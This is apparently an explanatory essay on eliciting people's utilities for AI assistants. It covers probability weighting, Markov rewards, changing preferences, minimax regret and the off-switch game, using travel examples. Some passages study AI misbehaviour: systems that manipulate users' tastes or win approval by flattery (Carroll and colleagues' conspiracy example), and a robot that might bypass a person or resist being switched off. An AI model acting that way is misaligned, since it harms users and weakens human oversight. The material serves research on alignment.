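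u(an hour late) = w(0.90) × 1 + (1 − w(0.90)) × 0 ≈ 0.71,

not 0.90. The assistant had been rebooking him whenever the connection had a 75% chance of being on time. With a utility of 0.71 it would gamble.

But nobody knows Ben's γ. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, measured probability weighting for gambles on years of life and found a median γ of 0.92 for gains, which would change Ben's 0.90 to 0.88. For 42% of their participants, γ was above 1, so the distortion ran the other way. Correcting everybody's answers with a γ of 0.61 could add more error than it removes.

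### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe's 1996 paper, *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed questions whose answers don't depend on the weights a person gives to probabilities. In each question, both options are gambles on the same event, and the person adjusts an amount.

Suppose the assistant wants Ana's utility for compensation above $100, and the event is that an inspector blames the railway for the delay.

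1. Fix two small reference amounts, here $0 and $50, for the case in which the inspector doesn't blame the railway.
2. Offer "$100 if the railway is to blame, $50 if not". Ask what amount x would make "x if the railway is to blame, $0 if not" equally good. Ana says $180.
3. Repeat the question with $180 in place of $100. She says $270.
4. Repeat it with $270. She says $370, and the assistant stops when the amounts cover the range it needs.

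Let s be the weight Ana gives to the railway being at fault, and 1 − s the weight she gives to the alternative. Her first answer means that

s·u($180) + (1 − s)·u($0) = s·u($100) + (1 − s)·u($50),

or, rearranged,

s·[u($180) − u($100)] = (1 − s)·[u($50) − u($0)].

Her second answer gives the same right-hand side, with s·[u($270) − u($180)] on the left. Setting the two left-hand sides equal and dividing by the weight s gives u($180) − u($100) = u($270) − u($180), so the assistant doesn't need to know s or how likely Ana thinks blame is. The four amounts are equally spaced in utility and can be assigned utilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The dollar steps between them grow from $80 to $90 to $100, so her utility is slightly concave.

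The argument works only if s is the same in every question. In the leading theories of weighting, an event's weight depends on whether it brings the better or the worse result. The reference amounts are therefore all below $100, so that blame always brings the better result.

Wakker and Deneffe tried this with 54 students and medical residents, who imagined having one of two diseases and choosing between two operations. One operation gave 5 years of life under the first disease and 6 under the second. The other gave 2 years under the first, and participants stated how many years it would have to give under the second for the operations to be equally good. Each answer became the starting point for the next question, and the average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. These steps should be equal in utility, so on a scale from 0 at 6 years to 1 at the person's last answer, the first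 answer should have a utility of 0.25. But when 20 of the participants valued it with a standard gamble, the average indifference point was 54%. In a similar experiment about money, it was 36%.

On the usual reading, these people value extra years of life very differently from extra money. The trade-off answers gave similar curves for both, so Wakker and Deneffe concluded that most of the difference comes from how people respond to risk and to the form of the question. The experiment shows that the methods disagree, but to believe that the trade-off curve is correct, we have to accept the theory in which the weights cancel.

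The questions are also harder. The researchers excluded 9 of the 54 participants, mostly because their answers were incomplete or implied that a shorter life was better. They excluded another 4 because no lifespan was long enough to balance the last question. The method also needs outcomes that vary in small steps, such as money or minutes of delay, so the assistant needs another approach for "trip missed."

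### Correcting the answers afterwards

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed keeping the ordinary questions and adjusting the answers. Besides weighting, they correct for loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. In a standard gamble, a person who thinks of the sure outcome as already theirs will see the gamble as a chance to gain 1 − u and a risk of losing u. At the indifference point these balance:

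w⁺(p)·(1 − u) = λ·w⁻(1 − p)·u.

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses, and λ says how much more a loss counts. Solving for u gives

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)).

Tversky and Kahneman found a median γ of 0.69 for losses and a median λ of 2.25. Using those values would considerably change the two travellers' utilities for an hour's delay.

| | Stated indifference point | Corrected for weighting | Corrected for weighting and loss aversion |
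|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Ben | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

In the years-of-life experiment, correcting for weighting alone with the same formula turns the average answer of 54% into 0.44, which is still far from 0.25. Correcting for both weighting and loss aversion turns it into 0.31. This check is rough because it corrects an average instead of each person's answer, but it suggests that weighting is not the only problem with standard gambles.

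Bleichrodt and colleagues report that their corrections removed the disagreement between standard gambles and certainty equivalents in an experiment. Lipman and colleagues ran a more demanding test with 97 students, who valued three states of ill health by standard gamble and by stating how many years of full health would be as good as 20 years in each state. For the mildest state, the gambles gave 0.75 and the other method 0.67. When the researchers corrected the answers using each student's own measured weights and loss aversion, the values were 0.51 and 0.49. When they instead fitted each student's weights with the one-number formula, the values were 0.60 and 0.50, so a gap remained. A designer who relies on published medians instead of measuring the person will probably do worse.

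Agreement between methods doesn't show that the corrected number is right. The Dutch national valuation of that mildest state is 0.876, so the correction moved the students' figures further from it. Some of the gap existed before the correction, because the students were young and healthy and their questions differed from the national survey's. The formula also assumes that everyone takes the sure outcome as their reference point. Answers from someone who compares everything with full health, or with arriving on time, need a different correction.

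### Answers that change from one session to the next

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. Three of the six had an obvious answer and three were controversial.

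The researchers defined stability as the share of times a person chose the patient they chose more often when the same pair was repeated. It can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered a pair 20 times by tossing a coin would average about 59%. Among the 52 participants who answered at least half of the questions, stability was above 99% on the obvious pairs and 86–88% on the controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 never changed their answer to a repeated pair. In the smaller study, with 19 people and fewer features to consider, stability on the pairs meant to be controversial was 90–95%.

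Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice (for one pair of patients, 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1). They also changed their minds more often when a formula fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar scores. Chen and Liu's error model predicts this for someone with fixed preferences who makes random errors. Asking such a person more questions will help.

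It won't help as much if people's preferences change from day to day, and Boerstler and colleagues think they partly do. They fitted a separate model to each session and found that two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models fitted to a simulated person with a fixed rule agreed on 89%. Models of two different people agreed on 73%, but each of those was fitted to up to 600 answers and each single-session model to at most 60, so comparing the two figures understates how much more people agree with themselves than with each other. The simulated person also never made a mistake, whereas random errors would pull a real person's figure below 89% even if their preferences never changed.

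Designers can distinguish the two explanations by repeating some questions within a session and others a week later. If Ana contradicts herself equally often in both cases, the assistant can treat the changes as noise. If she is consistent within each day but not between days, several short interviews are better than one long one, which would only measure one day's view precisely.

Unstable answers are a particular problem for methods that choose each question to be as informative as possible, because those questions tend to involve choices between options the person values almost equally. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that before relying on such methods, designers should check how much people's answers vary and whether the assumed model fits.

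The kidney questions involved no lotteries, and the participants had no stake in the result. Some evidence suggests that answers about lotteries vary too. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated six gambles in successive sessions, the correlation between people's first and second valuations averaged only 0.55.

### No preference between two goods

A person who keeps switching between two options may think they are equally good, or may have no settled way to compare them. Adding a small bonus to one option helps to tell which. Suppose Ana can get to a friend's farewell party or to a job interview, but not both, and she can't say which she prefers. If she were indifferent, a free taxi to the interview would make her prefer the interview. If she still can't say, she isn't indifferent, and her preferences violate completeness.

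A set of utility functions can represent preferences like these. One option is at least as good as another for Ana exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Her set might contain two functions, one for each way she sees the decision. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that such a set exists for preferences that satisfy independence, transitivity and a suitable form of continuity, even if they are incomplete.

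| | Friendship first | Career first |
|---|---|---|
| Farewell party | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Interview | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Interview with a free taxi | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Late to the party, interview by phone | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The assistant can already act on part of this. It should never make her miss both the party and the interview, and it should accept the taxi if she is going to the interview. It can also rule out the compromise in the fourth row. A coin flip between the party and the interview beats the compromise on both functions, with expected utilities of 0.65 and 0.55, although neither option alone does.

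The set doesn't rank the party against the interview. The obvious step is to ask Ana and, if it costs little, to hold both bookings while she thinks. If the assistant can't reach her, it may pick either one, or keep to whatever she had already planned, without going against her preferences. It could also average the two functions. The party and the interview then tie at 0.60, so the taxi decides between them, although Ana has just said that it doesn't. Averaging always produces an answer, but the designers, not Ana, chose the equal weights.

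A series of choices can leave her worse off even when each one looks harmless. Suppose the assistant swaps the party for the interview, and then swaps the interview for the party without the lift home she had arranged (0.75 and 0.35). Her preferences allow both swaps, but the result is worse than her original plan on both functions. The designers can prevent this by making the assistant remember the options it has given up and forbidding it to choose anything that is worse than one of them on every function.

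### Which answers to honour

People can agree about Ben's answers and his utilities and still disagree about whether the assistant should rebook him. Suppose the assistant establishes that his utility for an hour's delay is 0.71, and that he treats a 75% chance of arriving on time as if it were 57%. The assistant should gamble for him if this weighting is a mistake, because 0.75 is higher than 0.71, but should rebook him if it is a legitimate attitude to risk, because 0.57 is lower than 0.71.

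Decision analysts have mostly taken the first view. Wakker and Deneffe want to resolve inconsistencies rather than accept them, and Bleichrodt and colleagues correct people's answers for use in the expected utility formula. The best-known argument for this view is that anyone who violates the axioms can be led into a sure loss.

Someone with Allais's preferences who owns lottery C will pay a trader $1 to exchange it for D. If the draw picks one of tickets 12–100, she wins nothing with either lottery, so she is $1 poorer than if she had kept C. Otherwise, she learns that the ticket is one of 1–11 before learning which, and now holds a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. The trader offers her a certain $1 million in exchange for that chance and another $1. Like many people, she prefers certainty at this point, so she accepts and ends up $2 poorer than if she had kept C.

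The argument assumes that she takes each offer without thinking about the next. If she can see what is coming, she can refuse the first trade, or accept it and stick to D. But refusing leaves her with a lottery she likes less, and sticking to D means turning down the certain million when she would rather have it. People find that hard, but designers can program an assistant to follow the plan it started with. So the argument shows only that a system without a utility function needs a rule for sequences of choices, not that it needs a utility function. The rule about remembering rejected options serves the same purpose for incomplete preferences.

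The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that there was never anything to correct. In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, a rational person has utilities, probabilities, and also an attitude to how a gamble's good and bad results are spread. She starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. With outcomes ordered from worst to best, a gamble's value is

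u(x₁) + r(chance of x₂ or better)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(chance of x₃ or better)·[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If instead r(p) = p², improvements that might not happen get less weight. With the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million set at 0, 1 and 2, Allais's A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.990. C is worth 0.11² = 0.012 and D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.020. A therefore ranks above B and D above C, which matches most people's preferences.

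Buchak's mathematics is close to probability weighting, but she interprets it differently. In her view, someone who uses p² knows the chances but cares more about the worse outcomes.

Buchak's theory raises a difficulty for an AI that makes many decisions, because its choices can depend on whether it evaluates them one at a time or together. With r(p) = p², Ana should refuse a 75% chance of arriving on time, worth 0.56, and take a certain delay worth 0.7. If she faces 100 such trips with independent risks, and her utilities add up across them, taking every gamble is worth about 72.6 and taking every delay is worth 70. So the assistant should refuse every gamble if it evaluates them one at a time, but accept them all if it evaluates them together. Buchak can reply that this is reasonable, since a hundred gambles together are less risky than one. But the designers still have to decide whether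 the assistant should evaluate each booking separately or a year of travel as a whole, and they can't tell which from Ana's answers about a single trip. Under expected utility, with utilities that add up in this way, both methods lead to the same choices.

We can't tell from Ben's choices alone whether he has made a mistake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simple explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as that a person is trying to get what they want least. Any program that removes errors from people's answers therefore relies on an assumption about what counts as an error.

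Some experimenters found similar distortions when people valued guaranteed payments described in the same piecemeal way as a lottery, which suggests that part of the weighting comes from difficulty with the calculation, not from attitudes to risk. The assistant could show Ben 100 squares with 75 coloured in, or let him watch 20 simulated journeys. If his answers then move towards the stated chances, he was probably misjudging them. If he understands the odds and still wants to be rebooked, calling his preference an error means overruling him. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend their corrections only when the person can't be asked again.

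Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go much further. They argue that expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency, and that people construct their preferences from reasons and values that may not fit on one scale. They conclude that preferences are the wrong target for AI, and that a system should instead follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, negotiated by the people it affects.

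These objections to expected utility are strong, but they don't show that AI systems should follow role-based norms. Someone could reject the axioms and still think that an assistant should do what its user prefers, even when those preferences are incomplete. A better argument for role-based norms is that the axioms permit preferences for anything, including cruelty, so something else has to determine which preferences an AI may serve. Norms can also settle procedure, for instance by requiring an assistant to show Ben both bookings when his answers conflict.

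An assistant can't easily get a threshold for acceptable risk from its role. The norm "be a good travel assistant" doesn't specify whether a 75% chance of making a connection is good enough for Ben, and any threshold it did specify would be the same for him and Ana. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for learning reward functions in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Booking trains is probably one of those tasks, but choosing between the farewell party and the interview may not be.

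## From utilities over outcomes to an objective for an agent acting over time

Ana's answers to the lottery questions determine a utility for each whole outcome, such as 0.7 for arriving an hour late. An assistant that learns by trial and error usually works instead with a number it receives at every step.

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, which is a description of the present situation ("at the junction at 14:05 with a ticket for the 14:20"). It takes an action, which leads to a new state with some probability, and receives a reward, a number attached to that step. The return is the sum of the rewards,

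G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy (the rule for what to do in each state) with the highest expected return.

For a single trip, designers can withhold all reward until the end and then give a reward equal to Ana's utility for how it went. With γ at 1, the expected return equals her expected utility. But agents learn slowly from one number at the end, and some tasks, such as looking after someone's travel for years, have no end. So designers tend to spread the reward over the steps, which is easy to get wrong. Being an hour late lowers Ana's utility by 0.3, so a designer might subtract 0.3 from the reward for every hour of delay. Arriving four hours late would then lower the reward by 1.2, while missing the trip would lower it by only 1. The assistant would therefore let Ana miss the trip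 rather than arrive four hours late, although she prefers arriving late.

### Keeping track of what has already happened

The hourly charge fails because another hour lowers Ana's utility by an amount that depends on how late she already is. Attitudes to risk can also depend on the past. Suppose Ben's utility for money is the square root of his total gain, and his assistant can take a sure 4 or a 50% chance of 9.

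| Already banked | Sure 4 | 50% chance of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √4 = 2 | ½√9 + ½√0 = 1.5 |
| 16 | √20 ≈ 4.47 | ½√25 + ½√16 = 4.5 |

Ben wants the sure 4 when he has nothing, and the gamble when he has 16. No reward that depends only on the amount just gained can produce both choices. The assistant would compare r(4) with ½r(9) + ½r(0). The rewards it has already received add the same amount to both sides, so it would make the same choice in both rows of the table.

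The designers can fix this by adding the banked amount to the state and rewarding each step with √(new total) − √(old total). Starting from 0, the sure 4 gives a reward of 2 and the gamble gives 1.5 on average. Starting from 16, the sure 4 gives 0.47 and the gamble gives 0.5 on average. Over a whole day the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the square root of the final total minus that of the starting total. This reward works only without discounting, because the terms don't cancel when γ is below 1.

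Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that the same construction works for any vNM utility function over histories. The reward for a step is the change in utility it brings, and the four vNM axioms are enough to guarantee that such a reward exists. However, this reward may depend on the whole history, which an agent with limited memory can't store. In Ben's case, remembering one extra number is enough. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) includes the accumulated reward in the state in the same way and calls it the "stock".

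### The extra axiom for additive rewards

A reward that depends only on the current step is called a Markov reward. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) identifies additional axioms that lead from vNM utilities to something close to a Markov reward, and *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) reduces them to one, memorylessness. Under this axiom, a first step that leads to a choice between two lotteries over futures must not change which one a person prefers. Ben violates this, because banking 16 reverses his preference.

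The proof is short, and relies on the fact that a person's choices fix a vNM utility function except for its scale and zero point. Take any first step t, and let L stand for a lottery over what happens afterwards. Both u(L) and u(t, then L) assign a number to each L. Under memorylessness they rank the lotteries identically, and both are expected utilities, so they can differ only in scale and zero point:

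u(t, then L) = r(t) + m(t)·u(L), with m(t) above 0.

The shift r(t) is the reward for the step, and the change of scale m(t) is its discount factor. Applying the equation to each later step gives r(t₁) + m(t₁)r(t₂) + m(t₁)m(t₂)r(t₃) + ⋯. This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step and can exceed 1.

Bowling and colleagues use a closely related axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which keeps each step's discount factor between 0 and 1. For any step t and any futures A and B,

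1/(1+γ)·(t, then A) + γ/(1+γ)·B ∼ 1/(1+γ)·(t, then B) + γ/(1+γ)·A,

where γ is the discount factor for t. They prove that preferences satisfy this together with the vNM axioms exactly when a Markov reward with those discount factors represents them.

Suppose t is an hour's wait, A is a concert and B is an evening at home. If γ is 1, Ana is indifferent between two coin flips. The first gives either a wait followed by the concert or an immediate evening at home, and the second gives either a wait followed by the evening at home or an immediate concert. If she prefers the second, her discount factor γ for waiting is below 1. To measure it, the assistant can raise the probability p of the branch with the wait, in both gambles, until she is indifferent. Then γ = (1 − p)/p, so if she is indifferent at p = 55%, γ is about 0.82.

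### Discounting as a claim about preferences

Designers usually choose one γ slightly below 1 for every step, partly because it keeps the sum of an endless stream of rewards finite. This choice is also an assumption about how much Ana cares about later events compared with earlier ones. With γ at 0.99 per minute, a missed connection three hours away counts for about a sixth as much as one now. Pitis notes that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10%.

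Pitis also gives an example in which no constant γ below 1 works. An agent walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff, and can jump down to a lower path but never climb back. Pitis assigns plausible-looking utilities to seven such walks. If γ is 0.9, for example, the rewards that fit the utilities of five walks put the other two in the wrong order. A discount factor that varies with the state and action can fit all seven.

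Pitis allows this factor to exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the weight on the distant future eventually shrinks toward zero. Earlier theorists ruled this out because, they argued, repeating such a step forever would make utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that many steps can't be repeated forever. In chess, for example, a player can't keep making the same pawn move, so there is no need to assign a value to a game in which that happens.

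If the designers care only about the best policy, a constant γ is less of a problem. Pitis proves that for any preferences satisfying his axioms and any constant γ below 1, some reward makes the most preferred policy optimal. But that reward may rank the other policies wrongly, and agents in complicated environments rarely find the best one. An assistant that compares two imperfect booking policies could pick the one Ana likes less.

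### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues consider three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. For each, they prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, and they give efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or show that none exists.

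One of their counterexamples can be restated as a trip. Ana wants to go out by one route and back by another, and doesn't mind which comes first. If "coast out, hills back" and "hills out, coast back" are both optimal, the coast and the hills must be equally good on the way out, and also on the way back. But then taking the coast both ways is optimal too, which she doesn't want. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their extra axiom. Adding the outbound route to the state fixes the problem, as adding the balance did in Ben's case.

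Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version of the square-root problem. If two Markov rewards with the same γ of at least 0.5 rank all conceivable histories in the same order, their returns can differ only in scale and zero point. So if designers start with a reward for money, they can't find another Markov reward whose return is a logarithm, power or exponential of the original return, which are the standard ways to model risk aversion.

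The result covers histories that may be impossible in a particular environment. If every state can be reached in only one way, a reward can produce any attitude to risk, because each state identifies the history that led to it. But designers would need to know the environment in detail to write that reward, and it would not work in a different environment. Skalse and Abate find the same difficulty with instructions about what the agent could do, such as "always be able to get home tonight". With a fixed timetable, designers can list the states from which Ana could still get home and penalise all the others. But the list changes with the timetable, so no single reward works for every timetable.

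More memory doesn't help if a goal breaks the vNM axioms. Suppose Ana wants the cheapest route with at most a 5% chance of missing the trip. Route A costs $50 and has a 4% chance of failure, and route B costs $30 and has an 8% chance, so she picks A. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a friend will give her a free lift that is certain to get her there. The chances of failure fall to 2% and 4%, so both routes are allowed and she picks B. The chance of a lift is the same whichever route she picks, so switching violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints of this kind can violate both independence and continuity. Designers can still use algorithms for constrained problems to build an agent that obeys the limit, but it will not be maximising any vNM utility.

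Several later papers examine the effects of relaxing an axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops continuity but keeps memorylessness. The result is a list of rewards in order of priority, in which a lower reward matters only when the higher ones tie. This would suit the trip to the funeral, where Ana refuses any extra risk of missing it. But it would also make the assistant accept a four-hour delay to reduce that risk by a millionth, because exact ties are rare. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises completeness. A single reward can't represent someone who has no preference between the farewell party and the interview but isn't indifferent between them either.

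*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) narrows the independence axiom instead. Many training methods give an agent a bonus for keeping its actions somewhat random. If independence covers the agent's own randomness, a mixture of two actions can never beat the better of the two, so the bonus conflicts with the axiom. The paper applies independence only to randomness in the environment and derives the bonus from the remaining axioms. This makes such methods consistent, but it gives no reason to think that Ana wants randomness in her bookings.

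Despite these limits, Markov rewards remain the usual choice because they fit dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind many planning and learning algorithms (*The syntax and semantics of goals*, 2026). For Ana's trip, it is probably best to keep a Markov reward and add to the state the few facts about the past that her utilities depend on, such as the delay so far.

### When preferences change along the way

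So far, Ana and Ben have each had one utility function throughout the task. Suppose instead that the assistant books Ana the same kind of outing for two weekends, and that her tastes on the second depend on what she does on the first. The last three columns of the table add up her utility over the two weekends using her tastes today, at each moment, and tomorrow (the second weekend).

| | Score with present tastes | Score after one such weekend | Today's utilities | Each moment's utilities | Tomorrow's utilities |
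|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 6 | 6 | 6 + 6 = **12** | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Sailing | 4 | 9 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 9 = **13** | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Casino | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 10 + 10 = **20** |

Each objective leads to a different policy. If the assistant uses tomorrow's utilities, it turns Ana into a gambler because gamblers' preferences are easy to satisfy, and it ignores how much she would dislike the first weekend.

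Two of the three totals also combine scores from before and after her tastes change, and her choices give no basis for comparing those scores. Her earlier and later tastes give two utility functions, each with its own scale. If we halve every score she gives after the change, her choices then stay the same, but walking now wins in all three columns. Only the total based on today's utilities avoids the problem, because it uses a single scale.

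Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study these objectives in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, calling them initial, real-time and final reward. They argue that some existing systems already optimise something similar. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time count each click according to the user's tastes at that moment, which resembles real-time reward. RLHF often asks people to judge a response after reading it, which resembles final reward and can teach a model to win approval through flattery. The researchers acknowledge that these comparisons depend on simplifications.

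In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He rates the first at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises real-time reward over more than two steps will always convert him. Training on his initial preferences prevents this only if he starts as a sceptic. If the designers measured his preferences after he became a believer, the system would keep him a believer and would convert him again if he changed his mind.

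Serving a person's initial preferences can also lead to a change they regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then dislikes, and keeps him there.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system with a short horizon doesn't benefit from slow manipulation, but it does benefit from clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. With a long horizon, it avoids clickbait but has time to benefit from changing people.

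Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including one that uses the preferences people would have had without the system. Each either can reward unwanted influence or is so cautious that the only acceptable policy is often to do nothing. Their most cautious proposal allows a policy only if every version of the person that could come about rates it at least as highly as having no system. This rules out the casino if Ana would now rather stay at home. It may also rule out a language course or therapy if some version of the person would object.

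The examples are tiny and the researchers chose the numbers, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the designers know exactly how preferences will change, which real designers also have to estimate.

Ben's problem disappeared once the state included his balance, and designers could likewise add Ana's current tastes to the state. As Carroll and colleagues point out, this doesn't settle which tastes should count. Designers could partly address this by treating a change in her tastes as part of the outcome. The assistant could ask Ana what chance of two good walking weekends would be as good, to her, as learning to love sailing, and ask the same about the casino. She may welcome one change and dread the other, even if both would leave her equally satisfied. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't represent such preferences directly,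 and suggest extending it so that people can evaluate changes in their own preferences. Ana's answers would still reflect only her current preferences, and the designers would have to decide whether the assistant should follow those answers if she asks for the casino next month.

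## Acting for one person whose utilities are uncertain

Even well-chosen questions leave some uncertainty. Suppose Ana answered a few before her phone lost signal, and her answers put her utility for arriving an hour late between 0.65 and 0.8. Her connection has a 75% chance of getting her there on time. The assistant should keep the connection if her true utility is 0.65 and rebook her if it is 0.8, but it has to choose without asking her anything more.

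### Averaging and minimax regret

To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only the two ends of the range, 0.65 and 0.8. Based on earlier travellers' answers, the assistant assigns 0.8 four times the probability of 0.65.

| | If her utility for the delay is 0.65 (20% likely) | If it is 0.8 (80% likely) | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebook: an hour late for certain | 0.65 | 0.80 | **0.77** | 0.10 |
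| Keep the connection | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.05** |

The assistant can average each option's expected utility over the candidates, weighting each candidate by its probability. Rebooking comes to 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.77, so the assistant rebooks her. This is the same as acting as if her utility for the delay were exactly 0.77.

Craig Boutilier and several co-authors have instead developed methods based on minimax regret, which needs no probabilities for the candidates. As *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines it, the regret of an option d under a candidate u is what the person loses by not getting the best available option d′:

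R(d, u) = max u(d′) − u(d).

For each option, the assistant finds the largest regret across the candidates. It then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret for Ana is 0.10 if the assistant rebooks and 0.05 if it keeps the connection, so it keeps the connection.

This rule has the advantage of limiting the loss, as *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out. If Ana's utility is anywhere between 0.65 and 0.8, no other booking would have been better for her by more than 0.05. But the assistant would keep the connection even if it were 99% sure that her utility was 0.8. In *UCP-Networks*, Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001) recommend the rule only when the system has no probabilities for the candidates.

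The limit also holds only if every answer is right. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) rejects regret-based methods for realistic use because they can't handle people's imprecise and contradictory answers. If one of Ana's answers was a slip and her true utility is 0.95, she loses 0.20 by keeping the connection. Averaging handles slips better, because an error model can leave some probability on values outside the range. An assistant with good data on similar people should probably average, while minimax regret suits a new service that has no such data.

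### A common scale for the candidates

Both rules compare differences in utility across candidates, and Ana's choices between lotteries don't determine how those differences compare. Multiplying every number in the first candidate by 10 makes the delay worth 6.5, the connection 7.5 and arriving on time 10, but doesn't change the choices that candidate predicts. The averages do change, to 0.2 × 6.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.94 for rebooking and 0.2 × 7.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 2.10 for the connection, so the assistant keeps the connection. Multiplying the second candidate by 10 instead raises the connection's largest regret to 0.5, and minimax regret switches to rebooking.

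The table avoids this by giving both candidates the same anchors, with arriving on time at 1 and missing the trip at 0. This assumes that the difference between arriving on time and missing the trip matters equally under both. The assumption is reasonable if the assistant is unsure only how Ana feels about an hour's delay, but bad if it doesn't know why she is travelling. Suppose her utility would be 0.65 if she were going to a job interview and 0.8 if she were going to lunch. Missing the interview would be much worse than missing the lunch, but the shared anchors treat the two losses as equal.

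It is better to anchor the scale to outcomes whose value doesn't depend on what the assistant is unsure about, such as having $100 more in the bank or not. If catching the trip is worth ten times as much on that scale when it leads to an interview as when it leads to lunch, then 6.5 and 7.5 are the right numbers, and the assistant should keep the connection even though it thinks lunch is four times as likely. This scale still assumes that $100 matters equally to Ana in both cases, but that assumption is easier to defend for one person with one bank balance than for two different people.

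### What a question is worth

Now suppose Ana is back in range, and the assistant could cancel her return flight and book a night train. It assigns a 60% probability to her liking the change (utility +1) and a 40% probability to her hating it (utility −2). Leaving the flight alone has utility 0. Making the change without asking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the assistant shouldn't do it.

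If it asks first, it books the train when she says yes and does nothing when she says no. The expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, minus the utility she loses from being interrupted. It should therefore ask unless that loss is more than 0.6.

This assumes that Ana answers correctly. If she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.46, which is still much better than doing nothing. If the assistant is instead 95% sure that she would like the train, acting alone is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85. Asking is worth 0.95 if Ana never makes mistakes, but 0.845 if she is wrong 10% of the time. In the second case, the assistant does slightly better by not asking, even if there is no penalty for asking.

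### Assistance games and the off switch

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed a general model of this situation, now usually called an assistance game. A person and an AI system both try to maximise the person's utility, but the system doesn't know what that utility is. It therefore treats the person's behaviour as evidence about what to maximise.

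Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used the model to ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0. The night train example has the same structure, with asking in place of proposing and waiting.

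Write U for the action's utility to the person and π(U) for the probability that the person allows an action of that utility. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0),

which is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative. A rational person allows the action exactly when it is good for them. Δ is then the smaller of two amounts: the expected gain from good actions and the expected harm from bad ones. For the night train these are 0.6 and 0.8, so Δ is 0.6. At 95% confidence they are 0.95 and 0.10, so Δ is 0.10.

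With a rational person, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for the person. The robot then has a reason to leave its off switch working, even without a separate rule telling it to. This result depends on the robot learning from the person's choice. An agent that can't learn more about a person's utilities can replace the candidate utilities with their average, as the assistant did when it used 0.77. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that this shortcut fails when there is an off switch, because a person who presses it reveals that the action was worse than the robot estimated.

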